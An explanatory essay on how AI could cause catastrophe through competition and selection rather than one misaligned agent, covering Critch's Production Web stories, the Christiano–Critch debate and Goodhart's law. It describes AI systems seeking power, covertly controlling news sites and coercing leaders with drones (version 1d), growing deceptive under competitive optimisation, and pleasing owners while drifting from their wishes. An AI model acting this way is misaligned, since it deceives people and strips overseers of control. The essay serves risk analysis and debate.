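# AI catastrophe through competition and selection, without a misaligned agent

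## What does it mean for AI to cause a catastrophe without a misaligned agent?

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or another permanent loss. Many researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause one. In most of their arguments, the cause is a very capable AI system that has goals its makers never intended and takes power to pursue them. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a wiki page from a group that researches the future of AI, lists this as apparently the most discussed route to extinction. The same page has a much shorter entry on "destructive multi-agent dynamics", which doesn't require an AI with bad goals. In this scenario, competition favours any behaviour that survives well, and the outcome can be one that every competitor dislikes.

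An *agentic chain* is an argument for AI catastrophe in which one or more AI systems cause it by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. A *structural chain* is one in which competition, selection or institutions lead to catastrophe, and it does not start from an AI with wrong goals.

### The agentic chain

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave what is probably the most careful version. Carlsmith's six premises compress to five:

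1. People build AI systems that are highly capable and that plan towards goals.
2. Some of those systems have goals their makers did not intend.
3. Those systems seek power over people.
4. Attempts to correct them fail.
5. Humanity permanently loses its power, and this is a catastrophe.

Carlsmith uses "highly capable" to mean that a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The system must also plan using a model of the world that is good enough for it to predict the effects of, for example, having more computing power or stopping people from switching it off. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it models only the game.

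The second premise is *goal misspecification*, in which training gives an AI system a goal different from the one its makers intended. Carlsmith distinguishes this from ordinary failure with the example of an AI that tries to make money for its owner but picks the wrong stocks. That AI has failed, but there was nothing wrong with its goal. Misaligned behaviour is competent pursuit of the wrong goal, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation. The third premise rests on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so a good enough planner has a reason to acquire it.

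Critics can dispute any of these links. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, mentions doubts about whether the technology is feasible and whether anyone would have the incentive to build it. Power-seeking is the link that matters most for the structural alternative, because Carlsmith gives a reason to think that a catastrophe is unlikely without it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Similarly, an AI that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not resist when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and fix the problem before it reached an existential scale. Anyone who argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without a misaligned agent needs to explain why they would fail.

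### The structural chain

The answer on offer is that people may well notice, but that each of them loses by stopping alone. Stripped of detail, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at some task that matters.
2. Firms, states and individuals who hand the task to AI beat those who keep people on it.
3. Task by task, human influence over what happens shrinks.
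4. At some point people no longer have the means to reverse the change.
5. What happens next harms them, possibly to the point of extinction.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, is the main source for this bare form. Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single human or machine is the cause, then offers two explanations of the same disaster. The first is that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part. The second is that competitive pressure to produce more took control away from people and eventually drove them extinct. Critch thinks both are true, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. However, the first suggests trying to give each agent a strong preference against marginalising humans, while the second suggests trying to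 reduce the competitive pressure.

The argument depends most on steps 2 and 4. If delegating to AI brings no lasting advantage, or if governments can cancel the advantage, people don't need to give anything up. If they can take tasks back later, Carlsmith's point about noticing and correcting applies in full. Step 5 could also fail, since people could lose their influence and still live well.

The two chains also overlap. Carlsmith expects efficiency pressures to push towards ever more complete automation, as slow humans increasingly limit what a system can do. The chains still differ, because solving goal misspecification would break the agentic chain at its second premise but leave all five steps of the structural chain in place, at least in theory. Carlsmith and Critch disagree about how much that matters. Critch wants researchers to focus on many humans delegating to many AI systems.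 In a footnote, Carlsmith rejects this focus and says he would feel "substantially better" if AI systems reliably did what their own designers intended, but he does not argue the point.

### How obedient AI systems can produce a result nobody wants

Whether an AI counts as misaligned depends on whose wishes it is judged by. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow standard, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants. He called this property *intent alignment* in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

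Christiano's definition of alignment concerns only an AI's motives. An AI that buys someone apples because it believes they like apples is aligned, even if the person prefers oranges. An aligned AI can also miss a side effect, make a moral mistake, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano deliberately kept the definition narrow because he thought a broader one would include problems that are less urgent and probably need quite different techniques.

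The narrow definition considers only what the operator wants. In the AXRP interview, Christiano moves within a few sentences from an AI that does what "you" want to one working at cross purposes to "humanity". The difference is harmless if there is only one AI and its operator wants what everyone wants. The problem arises when many operators compete, because each AI can do what its own operator wants while their combined effect harms humanity.

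A small example makes this concrete. Three farming companies draw water from one aquifer, and each has an AI system that decides how much to pump. Each company wants its AI to earn as much as the law allows. If all three pump moderately, each earns 10. Pumping hard brings a company 4 more, but it lowers the water table, and that costs every company 2, including the one that did it. One company's earnings then depend on its rivals as follows:

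| | Neither rival pumps hard | One rival pumps hard | Both rivals pump hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pumps moderately | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Company pumps hard | 12 | 10 | 8 |

Pumping hard earns a company 2 more whatever its rivals do. So all three AI systems pump hard and each company gets 8, though every operator would have preferred the 10 it would get if all three held back. No AI disobeyed or misunderstood anything. Changing one AI would not help much, because if it held back for the common good, its owner would earn 6 while the two rivals earned 10 each, and the owner would have good reason to replace it.

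Economists call this a tragedy of the commons. Let *g* be a company's private gain from pumping hard, *c* the damage its pumping does to each company, and *n* the number of companies. A company gains by pumping hard whenever *g* > *c*, but if they all do it, they all end up worse off whenever *g* < *nc*. Both conditions hold here, since 2 < 4 < 6. Each additional company that pumps hard adds to the damage everyone suffers, so with thirty companies and the same *g* and *c*, each would end up at 10 + 4 − 60, a loss of 46.

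The example does not show that AI adds anything, because human managers would fall into the same trap. To show that it does, someone has to argue that AI raises the gain from defecting, or speeds up the moves until people have no time to negotiate. A drop from 10 to 8 is also not a catastrophe. And the companies could escape the trap by signing a contract and putting a meter on every pump, an obvious solution that a good AI adviser would point out to its owner. It is much harder to say whether rival states, or a whole economy, could make a similar contract.

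### Three readings of the phrase

"Without a misaligned agent" can mean at least three things:

- **(a) Every AI does what its operator wants.** The argument from gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop serving people once AI does the work, uses this reading, and so for the most part does Critch.
- **(b) Each AI pursues a slightly wrong proxy, and none plans to take power.** A proxy is a measurable stand-in, such as profit or approval, for something harder to measure. Christiano's account of proxy optimisation uses this reading.
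- **(c) No AI is misaligned at the start, but selection produces misaligned ones.** The researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument from natural selection uses this reading.

The phrase is literally true only on the obedient-AI reading, and even Critch does not stick to that reading. The automated companies in Critch's stories run on opaque networks of parameters that early training tuned for productive business, and people eventually realise that the companies' objectives are at odds with human survival. A sceptic could fairly say that the stories do contain a misaligned agent. Critch also quotes a mixed case from AI Impacts, in which a man called Bob gets a great business and an AI with its own values gets the future. This bargain benefits them both at everyone else's expense, and it requires both Bob's misuse and the AI's misalignment.

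The proxy reading allows for more misalignment. An AI that pursues approval when its makers wanted honest help has a goal they did not intend, which is a mild form of goal misspecification. But on this reading, the AI has no plan to seize power.

On the selection reading, misaligned systems exist by the end, and the dispute is over where they come from. *Moloch's Bargain* (Batu El and Zou, 2025) offers a small illustration. The researchers optimised language models to win over simulated audiences of shoppers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The result is decent evidence that rewarding competitive success can make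 models less honest, but weaker evidence about real-world selection, because the researchers applied the pressure themselves and the audiences were simulated. Audience approval is also a proxy, so the result would illustrate reading (b) nearly as well.

### Where the idea came from

The worry dates back at least to Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, which treated machines as a new kingdom of life. Butler suggested that usefulness to people plays the role among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants, so machines gain ground by serving people well, without any malice. Butler expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and to live comfortably because the machines would still need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. That comfort would last only as long as machines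 depended on people, and Butler noticed that people have an interest in building machines that can reproduce without human help. The letter proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

*The Future of Human Evolution*, a 2004 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a scenario in which people upload their minds to computers, copy themselves, and start buying mental functions from specialist modules, first arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Those who keep doing their own thinking lose out to more efficient rivals. Each purchase makes sense to the buyer, but the result could be an immensely rich society with no conscious being left to benefit. Bostrom also points out that a group can be outcompeted without dying out, if its numbers hold up while its share of the world's wealth keeps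 falling. He counts this as a disaster too, because of everything the group could have done with the resources.

Bostrom argued that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution, because any single country that protected valuable but unproductive ways of life would fall behind the others. He was less sure that such control would be needed. He saw no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that future competition would favor the wrong traits, and mainly wanted to challenge the assumption that progress is automatic.

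Scott Alexander's blog essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) brought the general pattern to a much wider audience. When one competitor gains an edge by sacrificing something everyone values, the rest must do the same or lose, and they all end up level again without the thing they valued. Alexander asks who keeps such a system going if everyone hates it. He answers "Moloch", a god's name borrowed from an Allen Ginsberg poem, which he uses to mean that nobody is in charge.

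*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) put the idea into terms that governments could use. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, categories that focus on the last step before the harm, such as the act of a malicious user or a careless engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added *structural risk*, which comes from how a technology shapes people's surroundings and incentives, and from how those incentives shape the technology in turn. A risk is structural in their sense if changing one agent's behaviour would make little difference. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On a prominent but contested account, the railways worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced states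 into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to start the war.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) uses the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 as its example from AI. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to have prevented the collision, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The crash was clearly an accident, but it also had structural causes, so the paper warns that a separate category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

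Structural risk is also much broader than the structural chain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind nuclear crises, monopolies and the erosion of privacy, none of which requires people to permanently lose control of the world. Critch added this loss of control in 2021 with the Production Web, a set of stories about companies that automate until they no longer need people.

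## How could competition between firms remove people from the economy?

Critch wrote the Production Web stories to illustrate a more general idea, the *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP). A RAAP tends toward the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is *robust* because if something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is *agent-agnostic* because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up.

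Critch adds that it may be easier to change the whole group's mind about the restaurant than to keep one walker away from it. He suspects some routes to human extinction work the same way. Aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained it in terms of roles. To understand why a market failed in this way, he would first ask whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators, and then ask what any one firm did. He thinks the most likely failures may call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

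A robust process probably has a mechanism that keeps it on course, which Critch calls a control loop. A thermostat, for example, reheats a room regardless of who left the window open. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions is slower and more expensive, so it loses customers to automated rivals. It must then automate too or shrink until its choices no longer matter. Nobody has to want this outcome, and Critch warns against treating the loop itself as an agent. He also thinks some RAAPs are good for people. For example, he endorses a proposal for a market in regulatory solutions that could keep pace with AI.

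The restaurant example is slightly misleading, because the walkers all want dinner and would turn round together if they heard that the restaurant had closed. But the companies in the Production Web could all learn that they were heading for disaster and still carry on, because any company that stopped alone would lose its business.

### From management software to a closed economy

In the first version of the story, 1a, competing tech companies sell software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff and settle disputes between colleagues without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives. Companies that hold back from using it start to fall behind their competitors.

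The automated companies then build a small economy among themselves. Materials, real estate, construction and utility companies trade with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can make almost anything given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Together they form a "production web" that can run without input from anyone outside it. One of the companies develops an AI engineer that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the web have retired all their human workers on generous terms.

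People have little to complain about at this stage, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies now make deals faster than human-run banks can process the payments, so they switch to digital currencies, and governments lose the paper trail that made audits useful. Courts can't do much either, because antitrust policy relies on a consumer welfare standard, which judges companies by whether they leave consumers worse off, and these companies do very well by that measure. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet.

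By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are everywhere, well defended and necessary for people's basic needs. The companies keep depleting farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until humans can no longer survive.

The most important step is when automated companies start to prefer trading with each other. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies, Critch and Russell (2023) trace this step to two pressures. Companies gain by running faster internally and by dealing with other companies that can keep up. Suppose an automated construction company needs steel, land and lorries. An automated steel supplier quotes a price within a second, while a supplier with a human sales team takes days to reply. The construction company's software will often choose the automated supplier even if its steel costs slightly more, because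 waiting would also delay the deals for the land and the lorries. Human-run suppliers then lose business even when they are good at their jobs.

The closed economy also doesn't need customers with wages, contrary to a common reassurance about automation. The mine sells to the steelworks, the steelworks sells to the robot maker and the robot maker sells to the mine. Critch and Russell conclude that once such a loop exists, nothing about production or consumption gives the companies a reason to protect human well-being. They compare it to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater without human involvement and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect. The comparison leaves out the companies' owners, and what the owners do with the profits is the hardest problem for the story.

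Critch and Russell also changed the companies' goals and the ending of the 2021 version. The companies in 1a loosely "maximise production", an odd goal for a company. In the 2023 version they pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human executives. The 2023 ending is less final. In the best case, people manage to organise a shutdown and then face decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. In the worst case, they fight the companies or die out before they can defend themselves.

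Critch and Russell offer several precedents for parts of this scenario. People built the fossil fuel industry, yet oil companies have interfered with regulation in many countries and the industry is now very hard to shut down. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and then guard the trees. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, although no firm had planned it.

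These examples give the argument only limited support. The oil industry is hard to close largely because people want its fuel, wages and dividends, so it is weak evidence about an industry that has stopped serving people. The flash crash does show harm that no single firm caused, but people stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, whereas in the Production Web scenario they fail to do so. Critch and Russell acknowledge this, and reply that a rescue may not always be possible once AI is more powerful and widespread.

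### What changes between the versions, and what does not

Critch retells the story with different details to show that the outcome doesn't depend on them. In version 1b, engineering is automated before management, and in version 1c, the banks and regulators resist more.

| | 1a: management first | 1b: engineering first | 1c: banks adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI takes over first | Management | Software engineering | Management |
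| What it takes over next | Engineering | Management | Engineering |
| How the companies handle money | They switch to digital currencies | As in 1a | They use automated banks |
| What governments do | They lose track of the companies | As in 1a | They demand detailed reports, then loosen the rules to attract business |
| How it ends | Resources that people need run out | As in 1a | As in 1a |

Version 1c includes a serious attempt at regulation. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why, and on how the spending will benefit society. Some countries then adopt looser rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose significance, so competition between states undoes the attempt to control competition between firms. When some people call for a shutdown, governments find that a shutdown would mean civil war against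 the companies and everyone who depends on them.

So far, events look more like version 1b. Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (February 2026) reported that the two companies' newest models could write, test and debug code with minimal human intervention, and that many developers were asking whether traditional coding was dead. This matches the opening of 1b quite well, but it isn't much evidence for the rest of the story. Critch argues that the order of automation makes no difference, so seeing one order rather than another can't tell us whether the later steps will follow.

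The variants have a more serious weakness. Critch argues that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because they find the market forces behind them realistic. But he wrote all the versions and gave them the same ending. He varies who automates first and how the banks respond, while keeping fixed the assumption his argument most depends on, that governments and banks eventually fall behind. He says himself that how or when they do doesn't matter. A better test of robustness would let governments keep up in one version and then explain how the same ending still follows. Version 1c partly does this, with its race between countries to loosen their rules.

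Critch also tells a much faster version, 1d, in which software programs run businesses by themselves and trade in a new digital currency. Within two years they have built free houses, won over the public and begun covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five more every day, so if materials lasted, one could become about 60 million in ten days. Critch uses this version to show that the same process can run at very different speeds. However, it is a poor example of catastrophe without a misaligned agent, because the software secretly runs news sites to strengthen its bargaining position and uses armed drones to pressure heads of state to comply. An AI system that does this is seeking power in a fairly ordinary sense, regardless of the market around it.

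### Flash wars

Critch also sees dangerous RAAPs outside the economy. In his "flash war", two countries each use AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each system retaliates automatically with everything the country has. In another, a human team watches the system's output and has public orders to do the same. In both versions, a malfunction sets off the war and everyone dies. Putting humans in the loop changes only who launches the weapons, because both versions rely on deterring huge threats with huge threats. Critch accepts that "accident" is also a fair description and that more reliable detectors would help. But a false alarm can have this result only if a country has already committed to massive retaliation.

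One commenter on the post suggested a version in which the AI systems mean well. Political leaders wrongly believe that their AI advisers are excellent military strategists. The advisers sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, the leaders agree, and the threats are triggered. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI risk, doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems so incompetent, since an AI good enough to get the job should be able to forecast the danger. The commenter replied that leaders might see an AI do well in many other fields and assume it was good at military strategy too. This is probably the clearest example in the discussion of a catastrophe without a misaligned agent, because the AI's judgement is at fault, not its goals, though it requires people to trust AI far more than they should.

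### Industrial dehumanization and the people who accept it

The 2021 stories do little to explain why people would let themselves lose everything. Critch gave a fuller answer in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), where he calls the process "industrial dehumanization". He divides industries into two groups. The *machine economy* builds and maintains machines, and includes mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The *human economy* serves people but is no use to machines, and includes healthcare, farming, education, entertainment and care for the environment. The machine economy grows while the human economy shrinks, and people eventually die from pollution, shortages, armed conflict or some combination of these. Critch considers this a more likely cause of extinction than losing control of one of the first very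 capable AI systems.

He expects it to happen because some people will tolerate it. He guesses that they will make up between 1% and 10% of humans, and that they will gain power by going along with the change until AI replaces them as well. He calls their attitude *successionism*, the acceptance of machines as a species that succeeds humanity within our lifetimes.

The label covers both people who welcome the replacement and people who care more about something else. Those who welcome it may think humanity deserves punishment for what it has done to other species, think a posthuman future is worth sacrificing humanity for, regard AI systems as our children, or love an AI partner more than they love people. Critch compares those who care more about something else to tobacco companies that get rich by making people ill, and to oil executives who ignore global warming. These indifferent people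 probably matter more to the argument, because indifference to distant harm is common and doesn't require a strange ideology.

Aligning an AI system to obey its owner perfectly doesn't protect humanity if the owner doesn't care whether humanity survives. Critch is glad that researchers are working on obedience, since it reduces the risk of an early loss of control. But he thinks it does nothing to stop the economy from shifting away from people, because successionists will order obedient systems to pursue successionist goals.

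Evidence on how many people think this way is limited. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch says that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seem comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* similarly complains that a large fraction of people in AI safety would accept replacement by a good enough AI.

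*The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article from May 2026, describes a symposium in New York about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. When a former congressman objected, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. That remark suggests successionists are organised but rare. None of these sources is a survey, and all of them presumably overrepresent people who enjoy talking about the end of humanity.

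Critch's remedy is to make humanity a powerful special interest. If industries that care for people prosper from AI, they will have the money and motive to lobby for policies that keep people alive. He chose to work on healthcare for this reason and cofounded a healthcare AI company, so he has a commercial stake in the proposal.

A reader asked how people could keep control of regulation without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that humans must, almost by definition, keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. This is true but unhelpful, since keeping that power is the problem he set out to solve. Another reader pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. If so, the main difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on what to do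 about it.

That second comment reveals a gap in the account. A tolerant minority of 1–10% can dehumanize the economy only if their tolerance makes them grow richer and more powerful than everyone else. Paul Christiano had challenged Critch on this point three years earlier.

### Why would an aligned company turn on its owners?

Christiano challenged this argument in the comments under the 2021 post. He accepted that competition pushes companies to automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as much as possible. But he argued that a company whose AI is aligned with its shareholders would do the same, and the shareholders could then decide how to use its enormous wealth. He asked at what point such a company would use its resources in a way its shareholders didn't want. Competition may determine how much a society invests and produces, but he saw no reason why it should determine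 what people do with the proceeds.

He pressed the same question at several points in the story. When board members start to worry that the company is only appeasing them, why doesn't its AI chief executive explain the situation to them? When food and oxygen run short, why doesn't the AI work as hard to secure them as it does electricity?

Christiano could imagine two answers. The aligned executives might have handed control to unaligned ones, but then the catastrophe would involve an ordinary misaligned agent. Or they might have to spend nearly everything on staying competitive. In that case, he asked what exactly they were giving up, and why they couldn't gather the same resources while still letting shareholders choose how to use them. He added that an owner who set aside some wealth for human purposes would lose influence only very slowly.

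The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reacted similarly and thought the AI systems in the stories were misaligned with their own users in the usual way.

Critch first replied by describing how a company might drift from its board's wishes even though its AI executive follows instructions throughout. At the start, the board and the AI meet regularly to check that the AI is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all the others stopped doing this, but they never reach an agreement.

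Critch also thinks alignment comes in degrees, and that a small shortfall can add up over many decisions. He points out that 1 to the millionth power is still 1, while 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). This arithmetic applies only if errors compound and nobody corrects them along the way, and an AI that mostly wants what its owner wants has a reason to help find its own mistakes.

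Christiano was not persuaded, and said that an AI that keeps its owner happy day to day while drifting from what the owner really wants is a textbook case of misalignment. An AI that does good things only when someone can check has exactly the fault that alignment research tries to remove.

Another commenter suggested that the two men imagined the meetings differently. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, then the AI is only slightly misaligned, and the problem is that competing firms can't spare even two days. If each correction takes a large part of the effort it took to train the system, the system was badly misaligned from the start. This seems right, and it means the disagreement is partly about how much work correction would take, which neither of them could have known in 2021.

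Critch then offered a scenario without misaligned machines. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture A' develops that puts efficient business and power ahead of those values. The change is too gradual to alarm the leaders of either culture into negotiating. A' helps A to outproduce B, partly by building fully automated companies. By the time A threatens to dominate B, the leaders of A have little power left to restrain A'. B responds by letting a similar subculture develop. People who don't care whether humanity survives end up controlling both cultures, and they eventually lose control too, perhaps willingly. The technology of A' is aligned with A' throughout, but the members of A' are misaligned with humanity's survival. They are recognisably the same group as the people called successionists in 2024.

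This answers the objection that the story depends on badly trained machines, but it makes the story depend even more on competition. Christiano asked why A' would win. People who care about human flourishing can also invest to have more influence later, so it isn't obvious that caring only about power makes anyone better at getting it.

Critch answered that B's easiest way to gain influence may be to invest in A' or copy it, which spreads the same habits. He also borrowed an idea from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with uniform values can coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. If the parts of each culture that maximise production share a simple goal, they might cooperate more easily than the cultures as a whole can.

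Christiano found neither point convincing. Copying A' makes sense only if A' is already ahead, so it can't explain how A' got ahead. On cooperation, he asked Critch to imagine widget industries in the United States and China. To overwhelm both countries together, the widget makers would have to help each other in ways the countries can't, for example by sharing what they know. But an American firm that gave its knowledge to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that charged for it, so the competition that supposedly drives the process would weed out the generous firm. Charging is also what the firm should do to benefit the United States.

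Critch replied that two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. He worried that the parts of each company best at such bargaining would be fast and simple, and less attached to human survival than the company as a whole. Those parts would gradually take over, even as each deal looked good for the company that made it.

Critch then said he planned to write a new post about the main confusions, and the discussion of A' stopped there. It had not explained where the initial advantage of A' comes from, or why companies would manage to cooperate on production when their owners fail to cooperate on staying alive.

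Christiano is more convincing about the stories as Critch wrote them. A company that stops returning anything to its shareholders and refuses to give their property back is not aligned with them in any useful sense. But another commenter's point supports Critch better than A' does. A company can raise the value of its shares by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. Each shareholder gains a little money from their own company's pollution but suffers from the pollution of all the others. The three farming companies and their aquifer have the same problem, which can arise without any aligned company acting against its owners.

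On this reading, the question is whether the owners could make a deal. Christiano thinks that aligned AI systems would warn their owners about the danger and help them negotiate. Kosoy suggested that people could ask uncooperative AI systems to design cooperative ones. Shulman argued that a few leading powers could force a slowdown, and that aligned advisers would tell their leaders plainly that they were about to die. He thought this would focus the leaders' attention as nuclear weapons have, and more than climate change has.

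Critch agreed that the catastrophe would be a failure of bargaining, and said he should have made this clearer in the post. He thinks people are on course to fail at that bargaining. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the story needed failures of both alignment and coordination to be plausible, and Critch agreed. The two sides ended up closer than the length of the argument suggests, but they still disagreed about how costly it is to protect human interests and how likely people are to agree to pay for it.

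### Does the story need efficient markets?

A reviewer of Critch's 2021 post admired it but questioned an assumption behind nearly every scenario, that a large part of the economy can always make the most efficient change and always does. In practice, big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against businesses that get rid of their staff. A firm with a famous brand, a patent or a local monopoly can keep its human managers for years after they have stopped being worth the money.

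The early steps of the story mostly still hold despite this objection. Automated companies only need to take most of the growth, not drive every human-run company out of business, for the human-run share of the economy to keep shrinking. This can happen even if many old firms are wasteful, as long as new firms can enter the market and buyers can switch to them.

Slack does slow things down, which could matter a great deal because Critch's governments fail mainly by not keeping up. An extra twenty years might be enough for them to work out what is going on. Competition is also less likely to be fierce in the industries in the closed loop. Electricity and water companies are often regulated monopolies, and builders and landowners need permission from local authorities for much of what they do, however quickly their AI negotiates. For the web to close quickly, governments would have to remove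 these delays or let the companies go around them. Version 1c describes a motive for doing so, since a country that removes them first will attract the companies and the growth.

The final step requires much more efficient competition than the earlier ones. For people to die, companies must go on using up land, water and oxygen even though their owners, or at least other people with some power, would pay to stop them. A company with comfortable profits can afford to leave a river alone, so competition forces a company to use the river only if it is close to failure and its rivals are free to use the river themselves. Ordinary, imperfect competition could therefore plausibly push people out of most jobs and many decisions. Extinction would require either competition so intense that nobody can afford to keep humans alive, or owners who can afford to and choose not to.

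## How could optimising for measurable targets sideline people gradually?

On Critch's account, people die because owners either can't afford to protect them or choose not to. Part 1 of Paul Christiano's earlier essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes another possibility, in which owners want to protect people but can no longer tell whether they are doing so. The essay covers what Christiano considers the most important problems if nobody solves intent alignment. Part 2 concerns AI systems that try to expand their own influence, which is a version of the agentic chain.

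### Getting what people can measure

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try a hundred messages, see which ones work and send more of those. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no result shows whether the help was any good, so the helper has to understand the question. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their real control over resources.

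Trial and error already favours the measurable goal in each pair. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Institutions would then run more and more on proxies, and the proxies would gradually come apart from what people wanted:

- Companies serve customers as measured by profit, and eventually make most of it through manipulation, captured regulators, extortion and theft.
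- Investors own shares in these companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they are having an effect.
- Police forces reduce complaints and make people feel safer, eventually by hiding failures and intimidating those who complain.
- Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, while voters lose the ability to see what the problems are.

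People notice the early failures and fix them with better proxies and special rules. But as the system grows more complex, finding these fixes becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people leave that to trial and error too, again optimising for a measurable target. Some states may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people can't agree on whether anything is wrong, partly because everyone is getting richer for a while.

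Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Humans might survive and even spread to other stars, but their values would be only one of many influences on what happens, and not an especially strong one.

One objection is that institutions have long relied on exam results, crime figures and profits, and people have mostly become better off. To answer it, Christiano needs a reason to think stronger optimisation will turn a useful proxy into a harmful one.

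### Goodhart's law in numbers

According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth illustrates this with a small model with only two quantities.

A hypothetical school values exam skill, *x*, and curiosity, *y*, equally. The true value of its teaching is *x* + *y*, but it can measure only *x*. Each extra point of either takes twice as much effort as the point before, and total effort is limited, so the school must keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. Neither *x* nor *y* can fall below zero. The school starts with 3 points of each, which uses 8 + 8 = 16 units of effort, and then pushes exam skill as high as it can.

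| | Exam skill (the proxy) | Curiosity | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Weak optimisation | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Stronger optimisation | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Maximum optimisation | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, because the school is using up 4 units of spare effort. Once those are gone, any further gain in exam skill reduces curiosity. Raising exam skill from 3.58 to 4 lowers curiosity by a full point, and the last quarter-point gain lowers it by two. Anyone who sees only the exam results sees improvement at every stage.

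The result depends on the starting point. A school that began with 2 points of each would have a true value of 4, so even maximum optimisation would leave it slightly better off. Neth argues that optimising a proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start if no other gain could make up for losing all of something the proxy leaves out. Many things people care about seem to meet that condition. But the proof concerns the long run and doesn't establish when the damage would occur.

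Neth also discusses a simple remedy: the school can manage without measuring curiosity if it has a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse, so that it can stop when they get worse and look for a better proxy. This is probably how institutions have coped with imperfect proxies so far. Christiano argues that people will lose that rough sense, because the same optimisation that raises the numbers also shapes what people see and hear.

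### What happens when people keep improving the measurements

Christiano described this loss step by step in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In an "outer" failure, people reward the wrong thing and the AI learns to pursue exactly what they rewarded.

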